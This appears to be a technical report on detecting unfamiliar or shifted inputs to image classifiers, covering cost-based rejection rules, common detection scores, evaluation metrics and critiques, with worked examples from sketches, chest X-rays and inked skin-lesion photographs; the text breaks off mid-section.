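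3. Look for a search for near duplicates of the test pictures. If they make up 3% of the test set, they can inflate accuracy by at most three points.
4. Find out which data the authors used to choose settings and design features, including in experiments that compare versions of their own method.
5. Check whether training involved an image generator or another pretrained model, which could supply the target style indirectly.
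6. Read the result for each domain, and compare it with training on the target if the authors report that. Small differences near this ceiling are not a good reason to prefer one method.
7. Before relying on the score, test the classifier on labelled pictures from the intended use that played no part in any earlier choice.

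## Deciding which inputs to answer and which to flag

The ResNet-50 that scored a respectable 77% on PACS sketches still mislabels almost one in four, so anyone deploying it has to decide whether it should label sketches at all. Researchers agree that a system should flag inputs from classes it wasn't trained on, but they disagree about whether it should also flag inputs from known classes that look different from the training data.

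### Treating a new style as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept every input from a known class, whatever its style, and flag only inputs from new classes. Their reason is that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. Rejecting a picture of a horse because it is a drawing works against that goal.

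They also built a medical benchmark on this principle. The classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 infection from 4,944 chest X-rays in one Spanish collection. It should answer chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them a medical school in Hannover, and flag 200 X-rays of bones, 544 CT images from a COVID-19 collection, and unrelated pictures such as handwritten digits. Answering the chest X-rays seems right, because a diagnostic system that flagged every image from a new machine would be no use outside the hospital that supplied its training data.

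The CT images are harder to categorise. Yang and colleagues count them as new classes, but a CT scan of an infected patient could equally be a known class ("infected") in a new style. It depends on whether the developer defines the class as "infected" or "chest X-ray of an infected patient". The benchmark also can't show that answering the other hospitals' X-rays is safe. All 375 come from infected patients, so a classifier that always output "infected" would get them all right.

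Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested what happens if a system accepts or rejects all covariate-shifted pictures. They used two classifiers for ImageNet's thousand classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50. The detector scored each picture by its largest softmax probability, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, labelled correctly | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, labelled correctly | CLIP, accepted |
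|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and others) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

If the ResNet-50 answered every sketch, three quarters of its answers would be wrong. If the CLIP system rejected every picture in ImageNet-R, it would discard correct labels for 60.6% of them. Its detector couldn't do this anyway, since it accepted 92.3% of those pictures. With the largest CLIP model that Averly and Chao tested, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 87.7% and the detector accepted 96.1%. A better classifier makes restyled pictures harder to reject, but there is little reason to reject them when it labels most of them correctly.

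### Changes in appearance that make an answer unreliable

Anthony and colleagues argue that a classifier should not be expected to generalise to every covariate shift. A change in appearance can hide, distort or remove the information the classifier needs, even when the correct label is still one of its classes. The task is then ill-posed, as it is for a sketch too crude for anyone to name. The classifier may still output a confident label, which may even be correct, but they would flag the input anyway because a label that is correct by coincidence is no reason to trust the system.

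Researchers trained a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign, using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested it on photographs with ink marks on the skin. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the ink was purple and by 9 when it was black.

Those drops matter clinically, but they don't show that ink makes the task ill-posed. A doctor could probably still judge most of the lesions, and so might a classifier trained on inked photographs. Anthony and colleagues had 2,358 such photographs but deliberately kept them out of training, so that the ink could stand in for artefacts that no developer had thought to collect. They consider this a realistic problem in medicine, where privacy and the practicalities of imaging limit what a training set can cover. The experiment therefore supports flagging inputs outside a particular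 model's reliable conditions, but it is weaker evidence about inputs that no model could classify.

Covariate shifts range from harmless to very damaging, with no agreed boundary between the two. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network was 93.7% accurate on the original test pictures. When they raised the brightness to two, three and four times its normal level, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At twice the normal brightness, the error rate has tripled but four in five answers are still right, so it isn't obvious whether a detector should count these pictures as out-of-distribution.

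### Separate detectors for new classes and new conditions

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) proposes detecting the two kinds of shift separately. In the paper's example, a self-driving car whose vision system was trained to recognise cars in daylight needs one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown class, and another to detect that night has fallen and accuracy has probably dropped.

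They describe a picture by two sets of attributes. The semantic attributes Y_S determine its class, while the covariate attributes Y_C can vary without changing the class. Each detector looks for a change in one set:

new classes: p_test(Y_S) ≠ p_train(Y_S)

new conditions: p_test(Y_C) ≠ p_train(Y_C)

Wang and colleagues would still prefer a classifier that worked at night. They want the second detector because classifiers usually get worse when conditions change.

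The proposal is attractive because the two alarms require different responses. None of the available labels can be right for the bicycle, so the system should always withhold its answer. At night, most of the labels it assigns may still be right, so the car could perhaps slow down and continue.

However, the experiments don't include a working pair of detectors. Wang and colleagues tested existing scores on each of the two shifts separately, and the same scores reacted to both. One score was the largest logit (the network's largest output before softmax). With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, its AUROC was 86.7% for the restyled pictures of ImageNet-R, 67.9% for pictures with noise, blur and similar corruptions, 80.3% for an easier set of new classes and 75.1% for a harder set. A low value of this score shows that an input is unusual, but not whether it belongs to a new class, such as a bicycle,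 or to a known class in changed conditions, such as a car at night.

Their measurements inside a smaller network suggest how a developer might distinguish new classes from new conditions. Pictures of new classes from the same collection produced almost ordinary activity in the early layers and differed only in the later ones. Pictures from some other collections, with different textures and colours, produced unusual activity in the early layers. A detector of new conditions could therefore use the early layers and a detector of new classes the later ones, though the separation was not clear for every collection.

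A developer can also train the classifier with examples of unfamiliar pictures, but has to guess which kinds will turn up. The Outlier Exposure method trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on pictures from an extra collection of outliers. In small-scale tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC of the softmax detector from 93.4% to 98.6%. In large-scale tests of covariate shift, it lowered the average AUROC of the largest-logit detector from 77.3% to 71.2% with one extra collection and to 73.1% with another. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the extra pictures resembled the outliers in the test.

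### Flagging whatever this model gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues think the cause of the shift is beside the point. A detector protects a system by stopping wrong answers, so researchers should evaluate it by how well it does that. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Let D_f be the set of inputs x for which the classifier's prediction f(x) matches the true label Ω(x). The ideal detector accepts every input in D_f and flags the rest, so the right inputs to flag depend on the classifier and can change when the developer retrains it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for detecting the classifier's errors. Because test sets come with labels, researchers can measure error detection directly, and Guérin and colleagues see no reason to measure the proxy.

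Their simulation of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, mentioned earlier, shows that the proxy can be poor. They paired each of three collections of familiar pictures with nine shifted collections. Three contained new classes, three contained changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. In the median experiment, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors for new classes, and a smaller share under the other shifts.

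The 93% figure depends heavily on the share of inputs that come from new classes. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on pictures from familiar classes, and a test set contains 10,000 of these and 10,000 pictures from new classes. The classifier makes 600 errors on the familiar classes and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect detector of new classes catches about 94% of all errors. If only 100 inputs in every 10,000 come from new classes, the same detector catches 100 errors and misses 594, or about 14% caught. Many deployed systems are probably closer to the second case, so the published figure may well overstate how many errors detectors of unfamiliar inputs would catch in use.

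The choice of goal also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across 54 combinations of network and shifted data. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the features of each class's training pictures and flags anything outside, caught the largest share of classification errors, but it did not stand out in the same way when they scored the detectors on finding unfamiliar inputs. They then built a simple version of it without the training pictures that the classifier got wrong. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flagged inputs that were misclassified stayed at about 68%.

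Averly and Chao take the same view and apply it to ImageNet classifiers. They tested five detectors on familiar photographs, four collections with covariate shifts and eight with new classes. The largest softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the five, was best at separating right from wrong answers on familiar photographs, whichever classifier they used. It was generally the best on covariate-shifted pictures too. No detector was consistently best on new classes.

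They also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* familiar pictures. The usual rule accepts 95% of all familiar pictures, including those that the classifier gets wrong. The suggested threshold is stricter because wrong answers tend to have lower scores. With a ResNet-50, it made all five detectors better at rejecting new classes, and most of the extra familiar pictures that they flagged were ones the classifier had mislabelled.

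Another of their findings is that more accurate classifiers have errors that are easier to detect. If this is right, work on generalisation helps detection as well. For covariate-shifted pictures, though, the measure exaggerates the effect. Averly and Chao use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the detector accepts):

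F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A useless detector that accepted every answer would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. Its F1 would be 39% for a classifier with 24% accuracy and 94% for one with 88% accuracy. Some of the upward trend in F1 therefore comes from the classifier's accuracy rather than from better detection. The result for familiar photographs avoids this problem because it measures the share of wrong answers accepted at a fixed threshold, and it also mostly favours more accurate classifiers. One exception is a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe, which was more accurate than many of the other classifiers but whose errors were harder to detect.

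"Flag the errors" is close to circular as a way to build a system. With two classes, such as malignant and benign, anyone who knew which answers were wrong could swap them and have a perfect classifier. Guérin and colleagues avoid this objection by proposing error-flagging as a standard for evaluating detectors, which developers would still build as they do now.

Lucky answers are harder to deal with. If the classifier happens to label the unreadable sketch correctly as "horse", an evaluation based on errors rewards the system for answering, but it penalises the same decision if the output is "dog", even though the sketch contains the same information in both cases. Anthony and colleagues rightly object to this. The solution is to judge the decision to answer by the probability of an error instead of by whether one happened.

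### Weighing an error against a flag

Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C_error and a flag costs C_flag. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is wrong. The expected costs are:

answering: e(x) · C_error

flagging: C_flag

Answering is cheaper when e(x) · C_error < C_flag, so the system should answer only if:

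e(x) < C_flag / C_error

The best available answer is the most probable class, whose probability of being wrong is one minus its own probability. The same rule can therefore be written as:

answer if maxₖ P(Y = k | x) > 1 − C_flag / C_error

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form, with the cost of an error set to one, and lets the cost of a flag vary from input to input. The system doesn't need exact class probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for two classes, if a flag costs 0.2 of an error, the system only has to determine whether the top class has a probability above 80%.

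If a classifier is 80% accurate on 100 images and each error carries a penalty of 10, answering all of them produces 20 errors and a total penalty of 200. Flagging all of them gives a total of 100 if the penalty per flag is 1, and 300 if it is 3. Flagging is therefore better in the first case and answering is better in the second. The rule gives the same result, because the 20% error rate is above the threshold of 1/10 in the first case and below the threshold of 3/10 in the second.

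A detector can do better than either policy if it separates easy images from hard ones. Suppose 60 of the images are clear and produce 3 errors, while the other 40 are unclear and produce 17. The error rates are then 5% and 42.5%, so under either penalty the rule is to answer the clear images and flag the unclear ones.

| Policy for the 100 images | Flag costs 1 | Flag costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 200 | 200 |
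| Flag all | 100 | 300 |
| Answer the 60 clear images, flag the other 40 | 70 | 150 |

The cost of a flag should include the delay, the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, those mistakes add 0.5 to the cost of each flag in this example. Some developers can't put numbers on these costs, but they may know how many flags their staff can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected inputs below a set limit.

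Even a measure that doesn't mention costs can imply them. Wang and colleagues propose Outlier-Aware Accuracy, which counts two kinds of success and divides by the number of test inputs:

OAA = (accepted inputs with the right label + flagged shifted inputs with the wrong label) / all inputs

For a shifted input with error probability e, answering scores 1 − e on average and flagging scores e. Answering therefore scores higher whenever e is below 50%, which is the同 threshold Chow's rule gives when a flag is half as bad as an error. That threshold may suit a photo-sorting application, but it is much too high where an error is ten times as bad as a flag, because the system would still answer inputs with a 45% chance of error.

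### The missing error probability

Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the true class probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. Estimated probabilities can be good enough on familiar inputs, where a developer can use labelled photographs to check that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. This check is of little use on shifted inputs, because the relation between confidence and accuracy may have changed.

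The brightness experiment shows how harmful this can be. Suppose a developer knows only that the classifier gets 6.3% of the original pictures wrong, and that an error carries 10 penalty points and a flag carries 1. Following the rule, the developer has the classifier answer, since 6.3% is below 10%, and expects 63 points per 100 pictures. If the pictures arrive at three times the normal brightness, the classifier gets 44.8 of every 100 wrong, so answering them all incurs 448 points, while flagging them all would have incurred 100. A system that used the confidence for each picture would do better if confidence fell along with accuracy, but nothing guarantees that it falls far enough. Anthony and colleagues warn that a classifier can stay confident after the evidence has gone.

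A more basic obstacle is that unlabelled inputs carry information about P(X) but can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition under which some borderline skin lesions count as malignant instead of benign. The photographs look the same as before, so a detector that receives only photographs gives the same scores, although the classifier is now wrong about many borderline lesions. No improvement to the detector can fix this, because the unlabelled data are the same under both definitions. For the same reason, the developer can't confirm from the inputs alone that a shift is only a covariate shift.

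The same gap underlies Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's claim that each generalisation method rests on an untestable assumption. They compare such an assumption to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove but nobody has yet refuted. Labels from the target domain could refute a method's assumption.

### Labelling a few target images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that the usual benchmarks pose a sensible problem. They ask why anyone should assume that a network trained only on photographs can classify cartoons. For rotated digits, they ask whether any features identify a digit at every angle. They also note that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of them.

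Their doubt is about what a developer can expect in advance, and later results don't remove it. CLIP classifies PACS cartoons very well, but its training data almost certainly included cartoons. Networks trained only on photographs, in the single-source experiments described earlier, were much less accurate.

A small labelled set is useful even if the developer never trains on it, because it provides an estimate of the missing error rate. Suppose someone labels 100 sketches and finds that the classifier got 80 right. By the usual approximation, a 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 12% to 28%. If an error carries a penalty of 10, this is enough to choose between answering all sketches and flagging all of them for both flag penalties above. Flagging is better if a flag carries a penalty of 1, since the whole interval is above the 10% threshold, and answering is better if it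 carries a penalty of 3, since the whole interval is below the 30% threshold.

Getting 20 of 25 sketches right would not be enough to choose between the policies, since the interval for the error rate would run from about 4% to 36%. If the penalty for a flag were 2, even thousands of labels might not be enough, but the choice would hardly matter because the two policies would incur about the same total penalty.

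The labelled images can also go into training, as long as the developer keeps some back for the measurement.

One hundred labelled sketches give an average error rate, but they don't identify which individual sketches to flag. They may include no examples of a rare class, and probably include none of the strange inputs that arrive once a year. Collecting them also takes time, and the system needs a policy in the meantime. If errors have serious consequences, it should flag sketches until the labels arrive.

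### The four inputs and an inked photograph

The table applies each view to the four pictures from the start of the report and to a photograph of a skin lesion with purple ink beside it. It assumes that the detectors work perfectly.

| Input | Flag only new classes | Flag unreliable conditions too | Flag this model's errors | Use separate detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a horse | Answer | Answer if the classifier is reliable on sketches | Answer if the label is "horse" | Report new conditions |
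| Photograph of a bicycle | Flag | Flag | Flag | Report a new class |
| Sketch of a bicycle | Flag | Flag | Flag | Report both |
| Sketch too crude to name, recorded as "horse" | Answer | Flag | Answer if the label happens to be "horse" | Report new conditions |
| Lesion with purple ink | Answer | Flag | Answer if the label is right | Report new conditions |

A system should flag the bicycles because they belong to no known class, so the probability of an error is 100%. Chow's rule flags them whenever the penalty for a flag is smaller than the penalty for an error. Softmax probabilities can't represent this certainty of error, because they divide all the probability among the known classes. A system therefore needs separate evidence of a new class before it can apply the rule correctly.

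Whether to answer or flag the horse sketch depends on the penalties for errors and flags. If a classifier is 77% accurate on sketches and an error carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for answering a typical sketch is 2.3. The classifier should therefore flag the sketch if the penalty for flagging is 1 and answer if it is 3. A sketch with an unusually clear outline may be worth answering in both cases. Always answering inputs from known classes is a poor rule for a system whose classifier can't yet do so reliably, though it is a sensible aim for the classifier.

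The decision is easier for the unreadable sketch. If all seven classes are equally likely, any answer has a six in seven chance of being wrong, so the system should flag the sketch unless flagging is more than 86% as bad as a wrong answer. The decision doesn't depend on whether the classifier guessed "horse".

In the medical case, a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to a missed cancer, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a flag, and let p be the probability that the lesion is malignant. Answering "benign" then has an expected loss of 50p, and answering "malignant" has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). To minimise expected loss, the system should answer "benign" if p is below 2%, answer "malignant" if p is above 80%, and flag everything in between.

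With these costs, the system would flag most doubtful lesions as long as p was accurate. But ink can make p inaccurate. If purple ink lowered the estimate for a real cancer from 30% to 1%, the system would confidently answer "benign". The cost rule can't catch this error, so the system also needs a detector that responds to the ink. This is the strongest reason to accept Anthony and colleagues' view for medical images, even though their own experiments on ink colour show that such detectors are far from dependable.

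Ink is also easy to deal with, because it affects one photograph at a time and a nurse may be able to wipe it off and take another. At a new hospital, every X-ray is shifted. Flagging them all sends the entire workload back to the radiologists, while answering them all means accepting an error rate that nobody has measured there. For a lasting change like this, the hospital should label a sample of its own X-rays, including some from uninfected patients, before it decides. Isolated artefacts are better candidates for flagging, since nobody can collect labelled examples of all of them in advance.

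### Regulatory guidance

Anthony and colleagues write that recent US and EU guidance has highlighted the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. They cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act and a US Food and Drug Administration document on predetermined change control plans for medical software that uses machine learning. They don't identify a particular requirement in either text, and the EU document is a proposal, not the adopted law. The citations therefore don't establish that either regulator requires a detector, or that a system must flag an input like the inked photograph.

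## Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

A developer can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs to a classifier that is already trained. The usual kind, called post-hoc, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and computes its score from numbers the network already produces.

1. Choose a score s(x) that should be higher for more unusual inputs.
2. Compute the score for familiar pictures that the network did not train on, and set a threshold τ that 95% of them stay below.
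3. Flag every new input with s(x) > τ.

In the PACS run with sketches held out, step 2 could use the 606 validation pictures. The threshold would accept 576 of them and flag 30. Using training pictures instead would make the threshold too strict, because a network is usually more confident about pictures it was trained on. The system would then flag more than 5% of new familiar pictures.

The procedure needs no unfamiliar inputs, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance which ones the system will receive. But it lets the developer control only how many familiar inputs the system flags. How many unfamiliar ones it catches depends on the score.

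### Five common scores

Here, a is the vector of features that enter the network's last layer, and fₖ is the logit of class k. Some scores use the logits, some the features, and some both. The formulas below give higher values to more unusual inputs, although many papers use the opposite sign.

The oldest score uses the maximum softmax probability, where pₖ is the probability that softmax gives to class k:

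s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

The score rises as the class probabilities get closer together and is highest when they are all equal. It does not depend on the overall level of the logits, since adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The energy score keeps that information:

s(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so energy is high when all the logits are low, whether or not one is well above the others.

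The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the features to the nearest class centre:

s(x) = min over c: (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training pictures vary less.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require each class to form one compact cloud around a centre. It first rescales the features to length one, z = a/‖a‖, and then finds the k-th closest training picture:

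s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The score is high in regions with few training pictures. The system has to store features from the training data and search them for every input.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a feature term to the energy:

s(x) = α · ‖a_⊥‖ − log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a_⊥ is the part of a that lies outside them. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. ViM can therefore flag a picture even when its logits are large, if its features contain something almost absent from the training pictures.

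### Three pictures and their logits

Suppose a classifier has three classes, horse, dog and giraffe, and produces the invented logits below. For the horse photograph, the exponentials of 5, 1 and 0 are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The top probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98, and the energy score is −log 152.1, or −5.02.

| Picture | Logits | Top probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
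|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −5.02 |
| Sketch of a horse | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | −2.46 |
| Photograph of a bicycle | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −3.20 |

The classifier labels all three pictures "horse". A detector that flags top probabilities below 0.7 withholds the correct label for the sketch but accepts the wrong one for the bicycle. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 flags both. No cut-off flags only the bicycle, because the sketch has a lower top probability. Energy ranks the pictures in the same order, so it has the same problem.

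A newer logit score doesn't help either. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an input by the average gap between its largest logit and the others, reasoning that unfamiliar inputs tend to give flatter logits. The average gap is 4.5 for the horse photograph, 2.25 for the bicycle and 1.25 for the sketch, so the sketch again looks the most unfamiliar.

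Softmax and energy scores can conflict on other inputs. Logits of 5, 4 and 3.5 give the same top probability as the sketch, 0.63, but an energy score of −5.46, lower than that of the horse photograph. A picture containing both a horse and a dog might produce logits like these. It would look suspicious by its softmax score but very familiar by its energy score.

### Counting AUROC and FPR95

For example, a detector might score 20 familiar photographs and five photographs of bicycles. Ten of the familiar photographs score below 0.2, nine score between 0.2 and 0.3, and one scores 0.6. The bicycles score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

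AUROC compares every bicycle with every photograph, which makes 100 pairs. The five bicycles outscore 10, 19, 19, 20 and 20 photographs, a total of 88, so AUROC is 88%. A threshold of 0.3 accepts 19 of the 20 photographs (95%) and one of the five bicycles, so FPR95 is 20%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and its meaning depends on which class is called positive. Here, familiar inputs are the positive class, as in most recent papers. If bicycles are positive instead, the detector has to flag at least 95% of them, which here means all five. The threshold must then drop to just below 0.2, where the detector also flags ten of the 20 photographs, a false positive rate of 50%. AUROC stays at 88% as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

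Papers are not always consistent about this. Liang and Hou's paper describes the false positive rate in words as the chance of mistaking a familiar sample for an unfamiliar one, but its formula gives the chance of accepting an unfamiliar sample as familiar. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* assigns higher scores to familiar inputs in its text, but its decision rule labels inputs with high scores out-of-distribution. Both are probably slips that did not affect the experiments. A reader comparing two tables should check whether each threshold accepts 95% of the familiar pictures or 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

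Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This makes benchmarks easier to compare, but a developer may be surprised by how many flags are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are bicycles, which are unfamiliar, and FPR95 is 20%. The system flags 80 bicycles and 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

### The "wrong questions" critique

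*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes to these scores can't fix them. Logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data. A detector is supposed to establish whether the input came from a different distribution, but a classifier trained only to separate known classes has no reason to learn what that requires. If it separates cars from trucks by features that a dog shares with trucks, it will confidently classify the dog as a truck.

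Researchers produced this failure deliberately by training networks on a few classes and testing them on dogs. A small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident on images of dogs as on images of trucks. Another, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

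#### Experiments on ImageNet

These networks had only two or three classes to learn, which hardly requires rich features, so the ImageNet experiments are a fairer test. Li, Lu and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and gave each an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate ImageNet features from those of a particular unfamiliar collection. The oracle made errors on the harder collections despite this advantage, which no real detector has. They call these errors irreducible, because the features of the two kinds of picture were too similar to separate. Even with the largest DINOv2 backbone, the oracle's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from the usual thousand, was more than five points below perfect.

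A second oracle computed the Mahalanobis score using only the features' main directions of variation, with whichever number of directions worked best on the unfamiliar collection. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, so the classifiers contained useful information that the ordinary score diluted with irrelevant features. However, the best number of directions depended on the collection. With one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that helped most against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on Textures (close-ups of patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

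Logit scores were unreliable for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure even though the photographs are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures, an unfamiliar class, as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections, FPR95 averaged over 60% for each of four logit scores.

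The critique's language experiment is less convincing. A model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so this is mainly a covariate shift, and accepting the pairs would be right if the model labelled them correctly.

#### Attempted fixes

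Li, Lu and colleagues examined the usual improvements and found that none removes the problem. Combining logits with features, as ViM does, helped on some datasets but could not recover information missing from both. Larger models and more pretraining helped steadily but slowly.

Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about the classifier's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar classes remain just as common. In an experiment with three classes, more training data made detectors based on this uncertainty worse.

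Researchers also tried adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then placed bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often failed to place hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Outlier exposure, the training on extra pictures described earlier, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten points. This is a serious drawback for anyone who also wants the classifier to generalise.

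Generative models seem better suited to the task, since they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. But the odds that x is unfamiliar depend on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between unfamiliar and familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model centred far below 0 flags the largest numbers and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. The perfect model does worse because it also flags large negative numbers, which are rare but almost always familiar.

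#### The best reply

The critique shows convincingly that no score computed from a classifier is reliable for every new class. But "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is only a linear classifier on the final features. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are not linear, and a detector can also use earlier layers that retain information the final features have lost.

Detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar pictures can perform worse on collections they have not seen. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained linear detectors of this kind on the features of 11 ImageNet classifiers. Their AUROC was 98.9% on pictures from collections used in training, but 91.7% on pictures from collections they had not seen. A score with no fitted constants, computed from the Mahalanobis distances to the different classes, reached 89.1%. On the smaller CIFAR-100 benchmark,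 the linear detectors fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the unfitted score's 80.8%.

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular collection. If the same is true of the oracles in the critique, much of their lead over ordinary detectors comes from knowledge that no deployed system could have. Existing scores may then be closer than the critique implies to what a detector can achieve without examples of the unfamiliar inputs. This is an inference from a different experiment, but the oracles in both were fitted in much the same way.

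Li, Lu and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is difficult because the numerator of their ratio requires an assumption about inputs nobody has seen. Any detector built without such an assumption has to use a proxy. The proxy's practical value depends on how well it works for the unfamiliar inputs that a system is likely to meet.

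*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds directly to the critique and calls its findings complementary. It reports that one benchmark's unfamiliar set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some detection failures are therefore caused by errors in the benchmark, but such errors don't explain the results on ImageNet, where the paper accepts that the critique used clean benchmarks.

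### The effect of ink colour

Anthony and colleagues found that artefacts can be harder to detect when they look less like the training data, contrary to what one would expect. In their skin-lesion experiments, red ink, which is close to the colour of a lesion, was easier to detect than black ink. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red than for black.

They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Here, the lesion corresponds to the white shirts. It is the classifier's region of interest, the part of the picture it learns to use.

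The study tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks. The researchers labelled the colour of artefacts in 11,355 images, mostly photographs of skin with ink or a colour chart in view, and repeated the main tests with 25 training runs. Most methods did worse when the artefact's colour differed from that of the region of interest. On the real skin photographs, feature-based methods dropped by an average of 7.1 points, and methods based on the classifier's confidence dropped by 1.5.

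A small drop doesn't make a method the better detector, however.

| Score, skin photographs with ink | AUROC, red ink | AUROC, green, purple and black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Nearest-neighbour distance loses over 15 points when the ink isn't red, but still slightly outperforms softmax probability, which loses only one.

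The red-ink result is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. Repeating the experiment with 25 classifiers shows that the result doesn't depend on one training run, but another 22 photographs could give a different figure. The colour charts provide a much larger sample, with 947 small charts in lesion-like colours and 1,186 in other colours. For these, the Mahalanobis score dropped only from 96.7% to 95.4%. On digitally recoloured charts, it scored 96.1% when they were lesion-coloured and 93.8% when they were black, so the effect isn't just due to which photographs contained which chart.

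The best evidence that the region of interest matters comes from chest X-rays. Researchers trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about six points of AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect, by about four points. The squares were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from what the classifiers had learned.

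#### Why high variance hides an artefact

The proposed explanation concerns how feature scores weigh different directions. For a single class, the Mahalanobis score is a sum over the main directions of variation:

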